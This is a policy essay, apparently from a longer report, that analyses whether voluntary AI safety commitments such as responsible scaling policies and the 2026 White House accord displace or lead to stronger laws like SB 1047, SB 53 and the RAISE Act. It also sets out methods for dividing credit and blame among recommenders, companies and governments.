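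A weak measure has a displacement effect if adopting it makes a stronger measure less likely, weaker or later, and a stepping-stone effect if adopting it makes a stronger measure more likely, stronger or earlier. Neither effect depends on anyone's motives. A company can sign a pledge to keep regulators away and end up giving them a model to copy, and a sincere pledge can make a bill seem less urgent.

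### How much displacement cancels the benefit

Let w be the benefit of the weak measure and s the benefit of the strong one, which would supersede it. Let p₀ be the chance of getting the strong measure if nobody adopts the weak one, and p₁ the chance if somebody does. Then

credit for the weak measure = (1 − p₁) × w + (p₁ − p₀) × s

The first term is what the weak measure achieves when nothing stronger follows. The second, which can be negative, is its effect on the chance of something stronger. In the example, w is 10 and s is 100. Suppose the law has a 30% chance of passing without the pledge.

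| Case | Chance of the law | Expected incidents prevented per year | Credit for the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pledge | 30% | 30 | – |
| Pledge displaces the law | 15% | 23.5 | −6.5 |
| Pledge has no effect on the law | 30% | 37 | +7 |
| Pledge is a stepping stone | 45% | 50.5 | +20.5 |

The pledge does net harm if it lowers the law's chances from 30% to below about 22%. But if the law had less than a 10% chance without the pledge, the pledge could eliminate that chance and still do more good than harm, because the law's expected benefit (p₀ × s) would be smaller than the pledge's benefit (w). Anyone who blames a weak measure for displacing a strong one therefore has to show that the strong one had a realistic chance of being adopted.

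Delaying a stronger measure can do as much harm as blocking it. Suppose a law would take effect in two years without a weaker pledge, but in four years with one. The pledge prevents 40 incidents over those four years, but the law would have prevented 200 during the two years it was delayed.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models when firms have a reason to cause such delays. Activists can boycott a firm, and the firm can end the boycott by regulating itself. If there is no regulator, the option to self-regulate helps the activists and hurts the firm. When a regulator exists, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, while the activists use boycotts to make those rules more likely. Self-regulation saves on administrative costs in the model, but it also leads to delays. Supporters of a voluntary pledge therefore have most reason to worry when regulators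 are ready to act.

### Voters, activists and officials

The best direct evidence of displacement comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on three groups that might demand stricter rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. The experiments tested how each group responded when firms adopted voluntary environmental programs.

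Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect on activists and officials is more worrying, since one might expect people who follow a subject closely to recognize the limits of a modest pledge. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, which is awkward for supporters of voluntary AI commitments because they usually treat wide adoption as a sign of success.

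These experiments identify cause and effect better than a comparison of industries could, but they measure what people say they want. The chance of a law passing also depends on lobbying, party control and recent accidents, so we can't work out how much it would fall from a drop in support alone. Malhotra and colleagues say their results show the limits of the strategy as well as its power. The study makes displacement a serious possibility for AI but doesn't provide a value for p₁.

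### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers evidence on the other half of the formula, the direct benefit of a weak measure. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for firms to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

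King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical firms, using reports that factories had to file with the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and line of business.

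Membership was more common among firms that polluted more than predicted, larger firms, firms with well-known names and firms in dirtier lines of business. According to King and Lenox, dirty firms have a reason to join because membership gives them some cover if anything goes wrong.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The difference is no longer statistically significant when each firm is compared with itself over time, but that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were rightly cautious about claiming that the program made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

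Compared with the years before the program, non-members' annual rate of improvement after 1989 rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. In the estimates for individual facilities, members sped up about half as much as non-members. Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%. Someone who saw only that fall, and knew that most large producers were members, might have given the program a lot of credit.

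King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more than members, by drawing outsiders' attention to firms without the label. If so, comparing the two groups understates the program's benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Neither possibility would show that peer pressure and shared advice were enough to change the members.

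The study did not measure whether Responsible Care kept new laws away. But if w is close to zero, how much credit the program deserves depends almost entirely on whether it blocked or prepared something stronger, and there is some evidence that it prepared something stronger. In its reply to the research, reported in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had by then replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal government report that credits the research with a direct role in improving the program. King has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Even if it is right, the improvement took more than a decade and relied on emissions data that firms disclosed because a law required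 them to.

Nuclear power had a stronger form of self-regulation from early on. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body whose standards were backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Voluntary standards and public regulation supported each other in the nuclear industry. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions, administered by well-informed outsiders.

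### What the critics of 2023 expected

Critics of scaling policies predicted almost immediately that the policies would displace stronger measures. Simeon Campos, of the risk-management group SaferAI, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies fell short of standard practice in other industries because they did not define how much risk was acceptable. Campos also objected that the name implied continued scaling was responsible and gave policymakers too reassuring a picture. The timing added to the worry, because governments were about to hold their first AI safety summit and companies could offer them a finished plan.

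Supporters of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) accepted that it would be a serious problem if the policies displaced regulation. Christiano thought in 2023 that they made effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had believed the opposite. METR responded to the same complaint in an edit that October, which said that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether RSPs would make effective regulation more or less likely, and there is now some evidence on that question.

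Voluntary policies have not kept governments from passing laws, so the critics were wrong if they meant that no law would pass. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 resembles the frameworks especially closely, since its central requirement is that a large developer publish a framework and follow it. Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted an Amazon executive who similarly called the 2023 White House commitments a foundation for work with policymakers and governments. Several people told Transformer that such commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

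But "foundation" can mean several things. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament had voted for rules on general-purpose models before Anthropic published the first RSP. Company frameworks probably influenced the Act much less than they influenced the detailed code that accompanies it. Laws also influence companies. Williams and Freund point out that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, is similar to what SB 53 already required companies to tell the state.

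The critics have a better case if they meant that governments would settle for roughly what companies were already doing. A voluntary framework can make a law more likely but also weaker. California is the easiest place to examine whether that happened, because a stronger bill came first there.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Wiener argued that it mostly required the largest developers to do what they had already promised, which is how voluntary commitments are supposed to lead to binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but all three opposed the bill.

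The California legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a bill aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report the following June emphasised transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

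| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Kept |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut a model down fully, before training starts | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
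| Whistleblowers | Protected | Kept |
| Large cloud customers | Providers must check who they are | Dropped |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Internal use of models | Covered by the safety plan | Covered, with regular risk summaries to the state |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the largest fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. The higher fines applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. An earlier draft of SB 53 included outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them.

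SB 53 is a heavily diluted version of SB 1047. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, which is the legal equivalent of the duty to hold back in the safety institute's advice. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it complies with SB 53. But a company that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law, which is an important change given what the earlier sections describe.

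SB 1047 had already failed, so SB 53 did not displace it. The alternative in 2025 was probably no law, since the same governor was still in office and had made his objections clear. If so, SB 53 deserves credit for everything it achieves. It is harder to say whether the companies' voluntary policies had helped defeat SB 1047. Newsom's stated objection concerned which models the bill covered, not whether voluntary policies had made it unnecessary. But opponents could have cited those policies in private, and the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that some officials would have been persuaded.

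The effect of SB 53 on other states is mixed. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 1047, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if the legislature amended it. The amendments brought it close to SB 53, removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created a unified benchmark. SB 53 seems to have displaced the stronger bill that both chambers had passed, because it gave Hochul a milder text that companies already had to follow. Without SB 53, though, she might have vetoed the bill or weakened it for other reasons.

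In Illinois, by contrast, SB 315 adds the yearly audit that California had dropped. So California's law probably limited what New York passed but gave Illinois a minimum to build on. One difference may be that New York's lawmakers had already written something stronger, which the milder text could replace.

### Does Europe already require a pause?

Karnofsky did not think any law had come close to requiring a pause. The strongest counterexample is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer that signs may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to reduce them before continuing, for example by withholding the model from the market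 or withdrawing it.

As written, this measure is a conditional pause. It covers development as well as release, so it goes further than SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. It also has no exception for a developer that fears careless rivals, which makes it stricter on that point than METR's 2023 proposal. The measure is therefore an apparent counterexample to the claim that no government has adopted an ambitious rule.

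The usual explanation is that each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must describe and justify, but the Code sets no numerical limit. A company that finds its risks acceptable can carry on, and Anthropic's history shows how much pressure there can be to conclude that they are. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused, though it still has to comply with the Act by other means. The Act scheduled the European Commission's power to fine developers of these models to begin only in August 2026, so there has been little time to learn which justifications the Commission will accept.

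The Code contains a stop condition, so the claim that no official rule has one is false. But the Code is not a counterexample to Karnofsky's narrower point that no law would make a company stop against its own judgement, at least until the Commission rejects a developer's criteria or the developer's finding that a risk is acceptable. An evaluator should record the pause as adopted in weakened form, with the threshold left to the adopter.

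This also affects how to judge Anthropic. It had signed the Code before it dropped its promise to pause, and it now publishes a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, as Williams and Freund note. If the Commission enforces the measure strictly, a public rule partly duplicates the promise that the RSP revision removed, but the loss is greater if the Commission accepts whatever criteria companies choose.

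### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new set of voluntary commitments at the White House, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

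The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to Duball, the controls are meant to track a model's capabilities and alignment, and the staff in charge need enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. Outside assessors then evaluate the company, and an independent board committee reviews reports on how the controls are working.

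The content responds fairly directly to the Hugging Face incident. It covers what models do inside a company, whereas the 2023 commitments concentrated on tests before release. But the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that can act against companies for breaking promises to the public.

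Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's reliance on auditors a giant loophole and asked who would audit them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on auditors, but the question is a good one. King likewise lists clear and impartial evaluation among the features of effective self-regulation.

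Several facts suggest that the accord could displace a law. Almost every leading US developer signed it, which fits the conditions in which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers were "moving together as one". Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked. Pressure for a law was also unusually high when the accord was made, after the break-in at Hugging Face and public calls to slow down from several signatories. In Egorov and Harstad's model, firms regulate themselves because they face a threat of regulation.

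There is a case that the accord could lead to something stronger. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. That seems to conflict with Trump's opposition to legislation, though he might accept a law that the industry had already agreed to. Audits would also give lawmakers a working practice and people trained to carry it out, which they lacked in 2023.

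Both cases depend on how likely a federal law was without the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach. If a strong law had perhaps a 5% chance, as his remarks may suggest, the accord is worth having even if it displaces that law completely, provided the accord prevents at least half as many incidents as the pledge in the example. If the July incident had raised the chance to 30%, even a moderate displacement effect is a concern. It is hard to choose between these estimates, but 5% seems closer to the truth for this Congress and this president.

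The larger danger may be to state laws. Congress has tried before to override state AI laws. If it turned the accord into a federal law that overrode them, the weak version would replace existing rules, including California's fines and Illinois's audits. The loss would be clear without having to guess what might have passed in the accord's place.

Events since September mildly support the stepping-stone reading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, less than two months after signing the accord, Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. The power to block training would provide the sanction the accord lacks, so at least one signatory did not consider the accord sufficient. But a signatory's support for a law is weak evidence that lawmakers will pass it, and in December Axios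 reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

California is suing OpenAI, alleging that the company's safety promises were deceptive. If the court agrees, companies could face penalties over voluntary promises that have no enforcement mechanism of their own. That would make the accord stronger than it looks, though it might also lead companies to promise less.

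The first unfavourable audit will be more informative than any of these statements. In nuclear power, the industry's own assessors could pass a bad report to a regulator with the power to close the plant. If the accord's auditors report only to company boards, lawmakers may never learn that there was a problem to act on.

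## Dividing credit and blame

Suppose an auditor working under the September accord finds a dangerous fault in a model, the company's board ignores the report, and the model later does serious harm. People who ask who was responsible might mean who caused the harm, who was at fault, or whose advice to trust less next time. These questions can have different answers.

Lawmakers could have prevented the harm by requiring auditors to report to a regulator, so their inaction was one of its causes. But the board deserves most of the blame, because it knew about the fault and did nothing, while nobody had told the lawmakers. Whoever recommended reporting to boards harmed no one but was wrong about how boards respond to bad news, which is a reason to trust their next proposal less.

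### Who caused the result

The usual test of causation, the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have happened without one party's action. It works badly when several parties are involved. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so each man's but-for contribution is zero. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused it anyway.

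AI developers make the same argument when they point to their rivals. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a way to answer it. Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy waits, ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her, but Suzy still broke it. Under the paper's definition, her throw is a cause because, if Billy still had not thrown, the bottle would have stayed intact without it. In the same way, a developer whose model did harm caused that harm, even if a rival was about to release something similar.

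But-for contributions can also add up to far more than the total effect. Suppose a recommender R proposes a safety measure, a company C can carry it out, and a government G can back it with a law. The number of serious incidents prevented per year depends on which of them act.

| Who does their part | Incidents prevented |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody, R alone, G alone, or R and G | 0 |
| C alone | 4 |
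| C and G | 10 |
| R and C | 20 |
| R, C and G | 60 |

Nothing happens without the company. On its own it takes a few precautions, which good advice or a law makes more effective. If all three do their part, removing R would lose 50 of the 60, removing C would lose all 60, and removing G would lose 40. The three but-for contributions add up to 150.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. Each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

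| Order of joining | R adds | C adds | G adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R, C, G | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| R, G, C | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| C, R, G | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| C, G, R | 50 | 4 | 6 |
| G, R, C | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| G, C, R | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 19.3 | 26.3 | 14.3 |

The averages add up to 60, apart from rounding. In general, if v(S) is what a group S achieves and there are n parties, the share of party i is the sum, over every group S that does not contain i, of

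|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) explains that this is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, renaming the parties does not change the shares, and a party that adds more to every group does not get less. The paper uses the rule to divide blame, but the mathematics is the same for credit.

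Now suppose G does nothing. R and C together prevent 20 incidents, and the same method credits 8 to R and 12 to C. Because G did not act, 40 more incidents occur. Suppose also that R could have proposed a milder measure that would have prevented 30 incidents without any law. If R could have foreseen that G would not act, both R and G are responsible for 10 of those 40. Adding G's 40 to R's 10 gives 50, which counts 10 incidents twice. Applying the Shapley method to the 40 additional incidents removes the double counting and assigns 35 to G and 5 to R.

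### Why the shares are less exact than they look

Only one row of the first table describes what happened, and the others are guesses. A critic of R might argue that the company and the government would have worked out most of the measure for themselves, and so put their joint result at 30 instead of 10. R's share of the 60 would then fall from 19.3 to 12.7.

The shares also depend on who counts as one party. If G is counted as two parties, a legislature and a regulator, and the law has no effect unless both act, the government's combined share rises from 14.3 to 21, even though nothing else has changed. Sempere found the same problem with a charity that sends out vaccination reminders. The charity's share fell from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when the government was counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, instead of one party.

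Some philosophers doubt that such a division makes sense. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no share of it belongs to any one ingredient. That seems right about R, C and G when all three do their part, since most of the 60 exists only because they acted together. The Shapley value splits that joint product evenly, but the even split is a convention and doesn't show how much each of them produced.

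A more practical objection applies if the shares are meant to influence behaviour. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) showed that under the Shapley value a party can receive more blame after choosing an action that improves the result. In the example of R and G, suppose R does propose the milder measure, and a law would add nothing to it. Without G, 30 incidents are prevented instead of 20. The shortfall from the ideal of 60 is now 30, and neither party could reduce it alone, so the Shapley value gives them 15 each. R's blame triples from 5 to 15 because R chose the measure that prevents more incidents.

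But-for blame does not have this fault. It would assign 10 to R for the strict measure and nothing for the milder one. But it also assigns nothing to G for the milder measure, so no one is blamed for 30 preventable incidents. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise that avoids punishing improvement but leaves some of the loss unassigned. For a safety measure, it is probably best to report both the but-for figures and the Shapley shares, along with the guesses behind them, and to use neither as a penalty.

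### Who was at fault

A party can cause a loss without doing anything wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much difference someone could have expected to make, with a discount for what it would have cost them:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the harm was under the action taken than under an alternative, given the beliefs held beforehand. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than the action taken. N determines how heavily cost counts as an excuse, and must be larger than any of the costs. If there were several alternatives, the one that gives the highest figure counts.

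Suppose a company expects a 10% chance of serious harm if it releases a model now, and a 2% chance if it spends a month on safeguards first. Then δ is 0.08. If the delay would cost $200 million and N is $1 billion, the company's degree of blame is 0.064. If N is $250 million, it is 0.016. The formula identifies the quantities that people arguing about blame disagree on, but it can't settle the argument, because the choice between these two values of N changes the result fourfold.

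**Control.** If a party could not have changed the outcome, δ is zero. In the worked case, G's absence accounted for a loss of 40, but G stands for many people with different amounts of control. A governor who vetoes a bill has far more control over whether it becomes law than a legislator in the minority.

**Foreseeability.** Formal accounts differ on whether a party must have known that it could avoid the outcome. The stricter form of responsibility in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) requires a group to have known this. That would be a bad rule for AI developers, because a company could escape blame by not monitoring its tests. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow evaluators to use the beliefs a person ought to have had. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely thought it was safe to drive. Under either rule, OpenAI's executives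 would struggle to claim they didn't know monitoring was weak if two employees had emailed them about it.

Whether R was at fault for proposing the strict measure also depends on what R could have foreseen. If p is the chance of a law, the strict measure prevents 20 + 40p incidents on average, while the milder one prevents 30 either way, so the strict measure was the better choice if p was above 25%. If R had good grounds for estimating p at 40%, R chose well but was unlucky, and caused 10 of the loss without being at fault for it. If everyone in the capital knew that the chance was nearer 10%, R was at fault.

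**Burden of compliance.** In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and hardly anyone would blame him for not doing so. Lost sales are a much weaker excuse, particularly when other people bear the risk. Developers usually cite a more serious consequence, that holding back alone would put a less careful rival ahead.

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate that situation with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, the fish will die out. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, and overfishes too. Each one's individual blame is close to zero, although together they have killed off the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore work out the group's blame first, based on how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then divide it among the fishermen. The group's blame is small if no two fishermen share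 a language, and large if they could easily have installed sensors or asked for a legal limit on catches.

By this standard, "our rivals would have done it anyway" is a good defence only for a company that could not have helped bring about an agreement. Six developers signed the September accord, so coordination was possible at least on terms that required little of them, but it is much less clear that they could have agreed on a pause.

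Doing one's own part does not remove all blame either. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's cases, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, though members could have lobbied one another with modest effort. Under one set of beliefs, a member who voted no has a degree of blame of 0.073, and a member who voted yes still has 0.022 for not lobbying the others. A company that keeps its own safety promise but does nothing to get a law passed is in a similar position.

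**Candour about changes.** The formula omits candour, but it matters whenever others rely on a promise. If a company announces that it is dropping a safeguard, lawmakers and customers can respond. If it drops the safeguard secretly, they keep relying on it, and the company is responsible for denying them the chance to respond as well as for the change itself. Announcing a change, as Anthropic did in February 2026, answers a charge of deception, but the company can still be blamed if the decision was wrong.

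Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that nobody should get more blame merely because the evaluator is unsure what they did. This protects individuals fairly, but it would reward secrecy in a company that controls the evidence. A better rule would leave the uncertain charge unproven and treat withholding records as a fault in itself.

US federal agencies already have duties of this kind. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, an agency that receives a recommendation from Congress's auditors must report to congressional committees within 60 days on what it has done about it. A later law requires agencies to publish a response to each open recommendation every year. These duties still need someone to enforce them. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that only four of the 19 major agencies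 it examined were meeting all the requirements by the 2022 fiscal year.

### Advising people who will not do their part

R's choice between the strict and the milder measure raises the older ethical problem of whether an adviser should recommend the best thing a person could do or the best thing that person will do.

Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith devised in 1978 and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) took up. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and get a second-rate job. If the professor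 agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no job. The professor could write the comments but, after agreeing, would not.

Possibilists think the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to the professor. Actualists judge each option by what would follow if it were chosen, so they think the professor ought to decline. Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they also hold that the professor ought to agree and then write the comments. They see no contradiction, because the two judgments concern different sets of options. A professor who did agree and write would have left no duty unfulfilled, because agreeing would then have led to the comments being written.

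A company deciding whether to promise a pause can be in the professor's position. The best outcome is that it promises to pause and does. If it makes no promise, lawmakers may notice the gap and write a modest rule. The worst outcome is that it promises, lawmakers rely on the promise, and it doesn't pause. Possibilism implies that the company should promise even if it is certain to break its word, which would bring about the worst outcome, while actualism implies that such a company should not promise.

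The standard objection to actualism is that it lets people escape their duties by expecting to fail. Actualism implies that the professor has no duty to help the student because the professor is lazy. The encyclopedia also describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, yet according to actualism he ought to kill the one. A company could likewise argue that it has no duty to promise a pause because it knows it would not keep the promise.

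This reply is convincing about the company but much less so about its adviser, because the company controls its own future conduct and the adviser must treat that conduct as given. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepted in 1986 that an adviser should sometimes tell people to do something other than what they ought to do. His example was a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Other philosophers, known as securitists, reach a similar division by asking what a person can now ensure. On their view, a forecast that someone will behave badly affects what they ought to do only if they can't now prevent that behaviour.

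So R can properly recommend a milder measure because the company would abandon the strict one, and the company is still at fault for being one that would abandon it. Feldman's adviser has to say something false, but R can usually avoid that by giving conditional advice that the company should promise to pause and keep the promise, but should not make the promise if it will not keep it. Possibilists can accept this advice too, since they distinguish what someone ought to do from what they ought to do given that they will not do the best thing.

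However, publishing a fallback encourages the adopter to choose it. As one remedy, R could ask the company only for the strict measure, and tell lawmakers what fallback to require if the company refuses.

### Whose advice to trust next time

Bayes' rule determines how much a disappointing result should lower confidence in the theory behind a measure, as with the surgical checklist. Confidence in the recommender is a separate matter, because a recommender gives advice many times and will adjust it to earn a good record.

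Official advisers often measure their success by how many of their recommendations are adopted. For 2020, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had a target of 80% of past recommendations implemented and reached 77%, according to its performance summary. GAO's *Recommendations* page puts the usual figure at about 75% over four years. GAO also counts the money its work saves.

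The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, makes finer distinctions. NTSB's *Status Explanation* separates action that exceeds a recommendation, action that complies with it, an acceptable alternative that meets the same objective, and unacceptable action. *Closed Recommendations* also lists "reconsidered" separately from the statuses for recipients who refused. In 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations and closed 67 as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The US Chemical Safety Board has similar categories and periodically surveys recipients of major closed recommendations to see whether they still adhere to them, according to CSB's *Recommendation Statuses*. AI safety could use similar follow-up surveys, because many companies have revised their frameworks after getting credit for them.

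None of these statuses records whether the advice worked. Suppose the chance of a law is 10% and R can choose its strict measure, the milder one, or a trivial one that every company already follows.

| Measure | Effect as written | Chance of full adoption | Average effect as adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, needs a law | 60 | 10% | 24 |
| Milder, needs no law | 30 | Nearly 100% | About 30 |
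| Trivial | 5 | 100% | 5 |

If observers judge R by the adoption rate, R should propose the trivial measure. If they judge it by what the measure would achieve as written, R should propose the strict one and blame the government when the measure fails. R then has no reason to find out what governments are likely to do. If they judge it by the results of the measure as adopted, R should propose the milder one, which does the most good here.

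If R is judged by results as adopted, and adopters always cut its requests in half, R will ask for double what it wants. Adopters will learn to expect this and cut further, and the one conscientious company that adopts the whole request will bear twice the necessary burden. The written advice also stops being a reliable statement of R's theory, so nobody can use it later to tell theory failure from implementation failure.

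Pressure to win acceptance can distort advice even when the adviser and the decision-maker want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows the value of two projects and a decision-maker who does not. They agree about which project is better, but only the decision-maker gains anything from doing neither. Project 1 is worth 1 or 7, and project 2 is worth 4 or 6, with equal chances. Doing neither is worth, say, 5.2 to the decision-maker.

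If the adviser always recommended the better project, the decision-maker would accept a recommendation of project 1, because it would be worth 7, and refuse a recommendation of project 2, because it would be worth only 5 on average. So when project 1 is worth 1 and project 2 is worth 4, the adviser recommends project 1 a third of the time, although both sides would prefer project 2. Someone making recommendations to a company that can always do nothing has a similar reason to favour measures that are easy to defend over measures that would help more.

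It would be better to judge R both ways, using the forecasts of adoption that belong in its theory of change. In the worked case, R might forecast that the measure would prevent 60 incidents with a law and 20 without one, and give the law a 10% chance of passing. If no law passes and the measure prevents 20 incidents, R was right about everything the case could test, and its forecast about the law has a squared error of 0.01. A rival that had promised 60 and given the law a 60% chance would have a squared error of 0.36. The same disappointing result should raise trust in R and lower trust in the rival. R's forecasts of adoption would still need some independent check, because a recommender that has predicted failure looks better if it does nothing to prevent it.

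Rewarding accuracy alone would be a mistake. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that an expert rewarded for accurate forecasts about the recommended option will prefer options that are easy to forecast. For example, if one measure is equally likely to prevent 0 or 60 incidents and another is certain to prevent none, an honest forecast scores 0.5 on average for the useful measure and 1 for the useless one under the standard scoring rule the paper uses. Experts will recommend honestly only if their reward rises with how well things turn out, as if they owned shares in the project. The proof assumes that the client follows the recommendation. If adopters dilute it, a share in the actual result still gives the recommender a reason to prefer the option that will do the most good once diluted.

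Claims about measures that nobody chose are also hard to check. R can say that the rival proposal would have been a disaster, and if everyone believes this and the proposal is never tried, no one will find out whether R was right. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* found that giving experts a strict incentive to be honest about every option requires the decision-maker to choose at random, with some chance of picking each one. Nobody will choose national laws that way, so claims about rejected laws deserve less weight than claims about adopted ones.

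Whatever the rule, someone other than the recommender has to apply it. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, which is about paid advice from AI systems and other advisers, argues that a report may be evidence for a decision "but it must not write its own answer key". Della Penna shows that honest advice survives if

γ > D + 2Lε

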